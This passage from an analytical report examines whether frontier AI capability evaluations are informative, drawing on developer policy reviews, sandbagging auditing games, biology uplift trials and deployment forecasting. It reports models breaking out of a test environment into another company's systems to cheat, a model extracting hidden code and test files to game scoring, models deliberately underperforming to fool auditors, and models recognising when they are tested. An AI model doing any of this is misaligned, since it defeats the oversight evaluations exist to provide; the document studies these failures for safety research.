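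Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings pile up before anyone acts on them. If they do, the company is short of capacity to make repairs, and more testing will not help much. If people act on findings as soon as they arrive, information is scarcer than repair capacity. For a release decision, an observer could also check who can delay the launch and whether that person sees the results beforehand. Results that arrive after the launch are too late to affect that decision, but the company could still use them to decide whether to withdraw the model or restrict access to it.

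The last possibility is that the test improves the decision but costs more than the improvement is worth. In the example, the 80% test would not be worth running at a cost of 15, and no test would be worth running at a cost of 40. The relevant costs include money, staff time, delay and, occasionally, damage caused by the test itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

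### Benefits to people other than the developer

A defender could fairly object that this model contains one developer making one decision. Evaluation results also reach governments, rival companies, researchers and the people who will build the next model. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out goals that testers often have, such as learning why systems are becoming more dangerous, predicting new sources of risk and finding ways to reduce it. CSIS wants government agencies that buy advanced AI systems to require repeated evaluations, and wants the people who defend against attacks to have a way to act on the risks evaluations reveal. Some benefits also come later. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, manufacturers that value only immediate rewards do no incremental testing.

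The same formula can count many of these benefits. Suppose a government also sees the result of the 50% test, which was worth nothing to the developer. The government can spend 8 on a precaution that prevents a separate loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. Without the test, its expected loss from doing nothing is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it should spend the 8. It should also spend the 8 after a flag. After a clean result, the chance of danger is 6.5% and the expected loss from doing nothing is 6.5, so it should not spend the 8. Its expected loss with the test is therefore 0.23 × 8 + 0.77 × 6.5, or about 6.8 instead of 8, so the result is worth about 1.2 to the government.

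The developer has to run the test only once, however many people use the result. To find the test's value to society, an analyst could add up its value to each user and subtract the cost once. A test that is not worth its cost to the developer could still be worthwhile for society, which would be an argument for someone else to pay for it.

If the government's precaution and the developer's safeguards prevent the same harm, the analyst must count that benefit only once when adding up what a test result is worth to its users. The analyst must also subtract any harm the result leads to. For example, a rival that learns a dangerous capability is within reach might rush to build it. For one decision-maker who uses a result correctly, information is never worth less than zero before subtracting its cost, but this guarantee fails when several people react to each other.

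The larger risk is that diffuse benefits make the claim unfalsifiable again. Whatever happens, a defender can say that the results informed the debate or will help researchers one day. To avoid this, the defender could predict, before the result comes in, who will use it, what they will decide after each possible result, and by when. For example, a defender might predict that a health agency will fund a vaccine stockpile in its next budget if a model passes a certain biology test, and will not fund it otherwise. If the agency then does what it would have done without the test, the benefit to that agency counts as zero.

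It can be hard to know what people would have done without a test result. Zhang and Esposito could not say whether evaluation had improved their interviewing system, because they had no unevaluated system to compare it with. An easy partial remedy is for officials or executives to record their provisional decision before they see the result. If they later choose differently, the result is a plausible reason, though they may also have learned other things in the meantime.

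A claim that a test will benefit later models should also specify when, because results become outdated. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about their system's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software release. The estimate is imprecise and concerns a system that its owner kept changing, so it does not transfer directly to a new model. But a defender who says that this year's results will guide next year's safeguards should explain why they will still be informative by then.

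For some evaluations done as basic research, nobody can say in advance which decision the results will inform. A funder could give these evaluations a fixed budget and, after a few years, check whether anyone had used the findings to build a better test or safeguard and whether other safety research had achieved more with similar money.

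## Whether proponents have said what would change their minds

Defenders of evaluations could make their claim much easier to test by saying in advance what would count against it. Suppose a building's owner relies on a smoke alarm. The owner could state an assumption, that the alarm works only with a charged battery, or promise a review after any fire. But an observer would know beforehand which result would change the owner's mind only if the owner set a failure condition, such as promising to replace the alarm if it misses two of the next ten test fires.

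The main proponents of AI evaluations have published many assumptions and some reviews. They have also published conditions set in advance, mostly for judging when a model is too dangerous rather than when a test is too poor to rely on.

### Assumptions and reviews

In a 2023 post, METR argued that responsible scaling policies should appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development would stop where tests found dangerous capabilities and continue where they did not. METR added its central assumption in brackets: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It did not say how accurate they would need to be, but it did say that a good policy needs tests that reliably give early warning without constant false alarms, and that nobody could be sure of building them.

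Apollo Research came closer to stating a failure condition. In its 2023 theory of change, it listed eight assumptions and wrote that if they are wrong, auditing may not be a good use of talent and time, "or else the auditing strategy will have to change significantly". For example, auditing will not be effective if a sudden jump in ability produces systems that can fool every auditing technique at once. If auditors see a system only after training, they also have to assume that it could not copy itself out of the developer's control during training. Other assumptions include that developers will not train models to pass the audits and that laws will require action on the results.

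Recent events cast some doubt on the assumption of a safe environment. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A defender can say that the assumption still holds, because a model that breaks into another system has not necessarily copied itself out. Apollo did not say what would settle the question, or how many of the eight assumptions would have to fail before it gave up auditing.

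UK AISI's approach assumes that light tests rarely miss what deeper ones would find, which would be easier to check. In October 2024, the institute described testing in tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, and if they produce a worrying or surprising result, the institute moves on to deeper tests, which can take several weeks and include trials with human participants. This saves effort, but the institute called it an open scientific question whether the light tests miss much. It could find out by running the deeper tests on some models that the light ones had cleared.

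Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more explicit about what has to be true. Anthropic broke its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and listed ways it could be wrong. For example, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If something goes wrong, outsiders can at least ask which claim was false.

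Proponents have said less about how a review could count against testing. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that if a model's release turned out to have been clearly unsafe, outsiders should audit the decision to release it. They also recommended that developers watch for unexpected behaviour after release and design new evaluations in response. This is sensible, but it means that surprises only ever lead to more tests. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach also concentrated on controlling models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, set out how the company would contain and monitor them from training onwards.

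### Advance conditions for models

METR wanted every scaling policy to name the specific observations that would make it unsafe to continue. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy included such limits, and the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that the company had concluded it was.

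Conditions like these make claims about a particular model falsifiable, since OpenAI could have found that Astra fell short. But they presuppose that the tests are good, so a developer can follow them perfectly without learning whether that is true.

METR did make one rough prediction with a date. It thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI first published its framework that December, and Anthropic later wrote that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed its example within months. This counts in METR's favour, but the prediction was only that the policies would spread, and they could have spread even if the tests were poor.

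There is no condition for giving up capability evaluations in Shevlane and colleagues' paper, METR's 2023 post, Apollo's theory of change, the UK institute's two descriptions of its testing methods, or Anthropic's 2026 review of its policy. One may exist elsewhere, such as in the full text of a company's framework or in internal documents.

### How Anthropic graded its own hopes

Anthropic (2026) published that review on 24 February, along with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, tied capability thresholds to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

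Anthropic had hoped this would do four things. Its own staff would build safeguards faster if they could not launch models without them. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might then shape laws. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. And governments would see the danger and help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

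Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

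Anthropic mostly failed to persuade others, though it saw "some of this effect". The thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation could not give decisive answers. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

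Governments did not step in as Anthropic had hoped. It wrote that they had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. This was a serious problem for the higher safety levels, because a report Anthropic cited from the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic thought that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would defeat their purpose, so it instead separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and promised a risk report every three to six months.

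The hope of persuading others depended more on accurate tests than the hopes that came true did. A company can build filters because it has publicly promised to, and other companies can copy a policy before anyone knows how well its tests work. But to persuade a sceptical government that a model is dangerous, a company needs a clear test result.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, reached a similar judgement about METR's post. The post had allowed that a company might continue scaling dangerous models if its rivals were doing so, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he thought METR had overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about AI risks. He added that it might also have underestimated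 the gap between failing to show that risk is low and showing that it is high, or overestimated political will. His judgement carries some weight because he was criticising an idea he had promoted, but he was also defending Anthropic's new policy, which gave him a reason to find fault with the old one.

### Which reading of the claim this damages

People who think that responsible development includes testing by definition can accept everything in Anthropic's review. The review doesn't refute the causal reading either, because Anthropic did not try to keep risk low without tests. It came closer to doing so when it applied safeguards without knowing whether its models needed them, but it applied them because its tests could no longer support the argument that the risk was low.

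The review partly refutes the comparative reading, under which tests must be worth the effort they take. Persuading other companies and governments was one of the benefits meant to justify that effort, and it mostly did not happen. This evidence is limited to one benefit at one company over two and a half years.

The quick biology tests may also have become less useful inside Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 of the policy to mean that ASL-3 safeguards should continue to apply to all the company's models. If so, the tests can't change whether a new model gets those safeguards, though they could still help Anthropic decide whether it needs stronger ones.

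It is unclear how much the tests are to blame for the failure, because governments that cared more about growth might also have ignored a decisive result. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra was much less ambiguous than Anthropic's biology results, so government responses to findings like it should help distinguish between the two explanations.

Anthropic kept testing after the review. Its August *Risk Report* covers updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company could keep testing because the tests are necessary, as a defender of the claim might argue, because they are somewhat useful, or because laws now require it to explain how it assesses risk.

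Mowshowitz judged the policy more harshly, calling it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. He endorsed Peter Wildeford's proposed test, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company is in the lead and does not at least follow the rules it recommends for everyone. This is a failure condition, but it came from critics and concerns self-governance more than testing.

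### Turning assumptions into failure conditions

Defenders who wanted to set failure conditions for the tests could start from *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which lists ten assumptions behind the use of evaluations to show that models are safe, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. A developer could also write down what it would accept as proof that an assumption was false, as the table does for four of them. "Proxy tasks" are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one.

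| Assumption | An observation that would break it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every serious threat | Someone does severe harm with a model by a route that was missing from the developer's written list |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous task | A model that failed the developer's capture-the-flag tests breaks into a well-protected system |
| Evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability | An outsider with ordinary access gets the model to do something that evaluators had reported it could not do |
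| Warning signs appear early enough for the developer to respond | A model shows the warning sign and the dangerous ability for the first time in the same round of tests |

These observations are useful only if the developer wrote down its assumptions beforehand. However, it may need to share its list of threats only with trusted reviewers, to avoid giving attackers ideas.

The condition for proxy tasks covers only models that the tests wrongly clear. Anthropic had the opposite problem in biology, where its models passed the quick tests but nobody could tell whether they were dangerous. A developer would need a separate condition for this. For example, it could stop treating a pass on a test as a sign of danger if novices helped by a model that passes do no better in a real laboratory than novices without help.

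Whether warning signs come early enough depends partly on how often the developer tests. Suppose a dangerous ability appears one doubling of computing power after its warning sign, and the developer tests each time computing power quadruples, which is every two doublings. There is then only a 50% chance that a test falls between the warning sign and the danger. Testing at every doubling would always catch the warning, but sometimes with almost no time left to act on it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the size of this gap, or even be sure that there is one, because the warning sign and the dangerous ability might result from the same underlying change in the model.

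Barnett and Thiergart would not give up evaluations even if all these assumptions failed. They think development should stop if developers cannot justify the assumptions, but that evaluators should probably keep testing because the results are still useful. Under their proposal, if the conditions in the table were met, good results would no longer count as evidence that a model is safe, but the tests would keep their other uses, such as showing that a model should be stopped.

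Their paper also argues that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. This premise bears directly on whether evaluations are necessary. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities before training it "a fun guessing game". If someone learned to predict dangerous abilities accurately from the way a model was trained, developers would no longer need to test each model to discover them. This would take time, because forecasters would at first need test results to check their predictions. But a defender of the claim could say today that such forecasting would be a reason to change position.

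### Judging tests one at a time

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that much of the work on evaluations followed the logic that something must be done, and this is something. He offered four criteria for individual tests. He thought a good evaluation should measure something researchers can study rigorously, be informative across a wide range of ability and not only around one threshold, concern a clearly worrying ability, and motivate a useful response. Ngo wrote that he often saw proposals that failed to meet any of these criteria, though he presented this as a concern and not a firm conclusion.

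On the last criterion, Ngo argued that evaluations should create clear points at which people will act. If nobody knows what action a test should prompt, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. Anthropic's experience fits this fairly well. Its policy specified which safeguards the company would add at a threshold, and the company added them. The policy could not specify what governments would do, and they did little. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic controls its own safeguards but not governments.

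Ngo also expected that product releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents would drive action much better than evaluations. Defenders of evaluations could rebut this prediction by showing that evaluations drive action about as well. In a reply to a reader, Ngo still supported funding talented people to work on evaluations and said he mainly wanted them to choose better projects.

### The reply that the field is young

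A defender could answer that people in new fields rarely say what would make them abandon their approach. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* compares evaluations to aviation. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Informal standards developed between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis began to support them only after about 1960. Apollo placed AI evaluations near the start of this process. It cited evidence that small changes in prompt formatting could shift some models' accuracy by as much as 76 points. When results are that sensitive, a strict failure condition might make evaluators abandon a good method because of how a prompt was formatted.

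This is a good reason not to demand that proponents say what would make them abandon capability evaluations altogether. Even medicine has no such condition for diagnostic testing as a whole, although doctors do drop individual tests that fail to help patients. The same reason is a weaker excuse for proponents not saying what would make them drop a particular evaluation, especially when companies already rely on it to release models.

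Anthropic has shown that a company can set this kind of condition for an uncertain research project. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own result, and the goal concerned safeguards rather than capabilities. But it specified the measure, the comparison and the deadline in advance, and evaluators could do the same for the share of dangerous abilities that a test detects.

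Waiting for the field to mature may not solve the problem. One reader of Apollo's post objected that aviation engineers need to show only what a plane can safely do, while evaluators often want to show what a model could never do. For some abilities, evaluators may therefore never have statistical guarantees like those in aviation. But Apollo also thought that a mature field should know how accurately tests on today's systems predict the abilities of future ones. Evaluators could start measuring this now by publishing forecasts before each new model and counting how many come true.

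## What experiments show about whether the tests work

To measure a test's detection rate, evaluators need the positive controls that Kaur recommended, which are models already known to have the ability being tested. Several research groups have built such models by training them to hide an ability in a way that the researchers can reverse. The groups then check whether testers can find or recover the ability without being told what was done to hide it. These models also stand in for a future model that might sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test.

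### Finding a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities in coding, mathematics and other subjects, then tried to recover them by training the models further on correct answers. A single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. The method was less reliable when the examples were poor, which would be a problem if a model could do things no human could demonstrate.

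Greenblatt and colleagues knew there was something to find, but the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had to work out which models were hiding abilities. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other three hid nothing, but some had harmless quirks that made them look suspicious. The testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models.

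They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models. They also wrote that they were confident only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was one of the two hiding abilities.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two correctly. They caught the model that had fooled them sandbagging, because training it on a single worked example sharply raised its scores. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which hid its ability only on capture-the-flag tasks, and they ran out of time before they could train it on one of those tasks.

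Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time, so neither score is distinguishable from guessing. A test that couldn't tell whether a model is hiding something would produce results like these, though five models and one team of testers are a small sample.

A developer choosing safeguards mostly needs to know how capable the model is, whether or not it was hiding anything, and the results for measuring capability were much better. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training both sandbagging models on one correct answer to a task restored their full performance on it. The training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. That is less of a problem for estimating capability, because anyone who stole the model's weights could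 train it in the same way.

But the example had to come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. Evaluators can easily write a correct solution to a hacking puzzle, but they may not have one for making a weapon, and would have good reasons not to produce it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that hidden abilities may be easier to recover in a model trained to underperform than in one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

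Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, partly avoided the need for examples of the dangerous task. They adjusted a model's internal activity as it answered, setting a few components to their values from when the model answers honestly. On eleven models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the performance the models were hiding, about as much as further training did. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding. The method recovered 99% of the hidden performance in a small model that had learned, through rewards, to answer wrongly when it saw signs of an evaluation.

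However, Le and colleagues needed a few examples of the model answering honestly to find the adjustment, and they had these because they had built the models. Evaluators given an unfamiliar model would first have to find such examples. The method also failed on one kind of concealment.

A comparison from November shows how much the choice of method can matter. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) covers four versions of a model called Mistral. These versions concealed abilities in two ways, labelled A and B here. The table gives the share of questions each version answered correctly.

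| Method | A, base model | A, instruction-trained | B, base model | B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Show it five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Train it further (small update) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Train it further (full update) | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Add random noise to its weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
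| The paper's new method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Further training, which worked so well in the earlier experiments, recovered little performance from the two models in the A columns. Showing those models five worked examples did better. But an evaluator who relied on worked examples would have scored the third model at 27% when it could reach 61%. A detection rate therefore applies only to the methods used and the kind of concealment tested. When a developer reports that it "used strong elicitation" and found nothing, an outsider needs to know which methods it tried.

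Testers who can see only a model's answers can look for odd patterns in them, such as failures on easy questions alongside successes on hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a check of this kind, set to wrongly flag 10% of models that are not underperforming. It caught 80% to 100% of runs in which a model underperformed on targeted questions. When the model underperformed evenly across all questions, it caught 18%, 20% or 70% of runs, depending on how the researchers framed the task. Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs. At an 18% detection rate, a clean result lowers the odds that a model is underperforming by only about 9%.

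In hidden-ability experiments, some method recovered much of what was hidden in most of the models. If no method had worked, evaluators could learn almost nothing from a null result on a model that might be sandbagging. But the best results came when researchers knew what they were looking for, and evaluators testing a new model usually don't.

### From written tests to the laboratory

An evaluator might measure a model's knowledge perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model would help someone do harm. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

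In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

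Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing people's chances of success by about three quarters, and also with it more than doubling them.

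So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

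The effect was much larger on written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices many of the same models and eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised the odds of a correct answer 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which was also used to compare o3 with virologists, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%.

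The 1.42 and the 4.16 are not directly comparable, since one is a ratio of success rates and the other a ratio of odds, and the participants differed. But the gap is large enough to need explaining, and part of the reason may be that novices do not get the best out of a model. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

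If written tests were uninformative about laboratory work, high-scoring models would help novices no more than low-scoring ones. Hong and colleagues could not check this in their 2025 trial, because everyone in the AI group had high-scoring models. A future trial could check it by giving a third group an older, weaker model. The 2025 trial does give reason to doubt that an expert-level score implies a large effect on novices, because its combined estimate makes an effect above 2.6-fold unlikely.

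Here the written tests overstated the risk, whereas the testers in Taylor and colleagues' game cleared a model that was hiding its abilities. A false alarm is usually the safer mistake, though it can lead a developer to restrict a model that would have given novices little help. But the trial itself might understate the risk. METR notes that real attackers could have longer to learn to use the models, and that other people may build tools that make the models more useful. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so their results do not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

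The trial would have been unnecessary if experts could have predicted its result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made while the trial was under way. The participants were biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
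|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate estimates. This is some of the best evidence that testing provides information that expert judgement does not, although it supports laboratory trials more than the quick written tests developers usually run.

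The result also changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If everyone had kept their estimate, these forecasters would have learned nothing from the trial that they considered relevant to the risk.

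Trials like this are slow, however. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic cited the same delay as one reason the wet-lab trial it supported left biological risk in a "zone of ambiguity". The published trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quick tests, which developers would still run on every model. That would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

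### Forecasts checked after release

A developer can also check its tests against what a model does once people are using it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a study of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The study is more about behaviour than capability, because it measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which may be very different from what it could do for a determined attacker. But developers could also apply its method of making a forecast and then scoring it to capability tests.

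Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they graded real conversations with it in the same way and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

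They compared this method with one of OpenAI's ordinary evaluations, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The ordinary evaluation was right in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss, though with only 13 cases its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. It may still be good at exposing failures, which is what OpenAI chose the prompts to do.

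The simulation did less well when compared with a simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, contrary to the hypothesis Williams and colleagues had registered. It was closer than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Forecasts are most useful in those cases, but a developer can't know beforehand which they will be.

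Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, and estimated that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even with better engineering, a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

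The study's researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary evaluations as tests, including evaluations of coding and mathematics. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Recognising a test does not mean behaving differently in it, but a model trying to hide an ability only from evaluators would have little trouble telling when to do so.

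### A measurement that depended on the scoring

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed for a different reason. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

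Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

If a model fails most of the long tasks, the data determine $h$ fairly well. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, $h$ is close to or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. GPT-5.6 Sol was strong enough that its estimate depended heavily on those few tasks, and it cheated on some of them. In one, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score it.

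METR (2026) detected more cheating in one public model than in any other it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

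The estimate ranges from a day's work to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. A range that wide cannot help anyone decide whether a model is close to automating AI research. So the result that would show a test to be uninformative did occur in this case. METR recognised this and said that none of the figures was a robust measurement.

How to score cheating depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that fakes its results would be a poor substitute for a researcher, which is a reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that finds hidden code and gets around restrictions shows some hacking skill, so an evaluator testing whether it can break into computer systems would not want to score that as inability.

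METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those scores also came from capability tests, and the trend consists of years of earlier test results. METR managed without its own main test, which counts against relying on one test, but this does not show that it could have made the judgement without any.

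METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then have to tell whether a model had improved or become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks they cannot do this with a traditional pre-release test, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

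## Capabilities found after release

After a developer releases a model, its users test it far more extensively than any evaluator could, and some are criminals or spies with a strong motive to find dangerous abilities. If null results are reliable, users should rarely find an ability that evaluators reported absent.

A surprising ability counts as a missed capability only if evaluators tested for it, they or the developer reported it as absent or below a threshold, and the same model later showed it without being retrained. Many alarming surprises do not meet all of these conditions, so they are not errors by the evaluators.

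If nobody tested for an ability that was discovered after release, the evaluators' list of threats was incomplete, but no test result was wrong. A test also didn't fail if evaluators measured an ability correctly and someone then used it in a way they hadn't foreseen. An ability that appears when people build better tools around a model is harder to classify, because building good tools is also part of elicitation. A reasonable rule is to count such an ability as missed only if evaluators could have built similar tools at the time of the test, for about what an attacker would spend.

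### The 2025 espionage campaign

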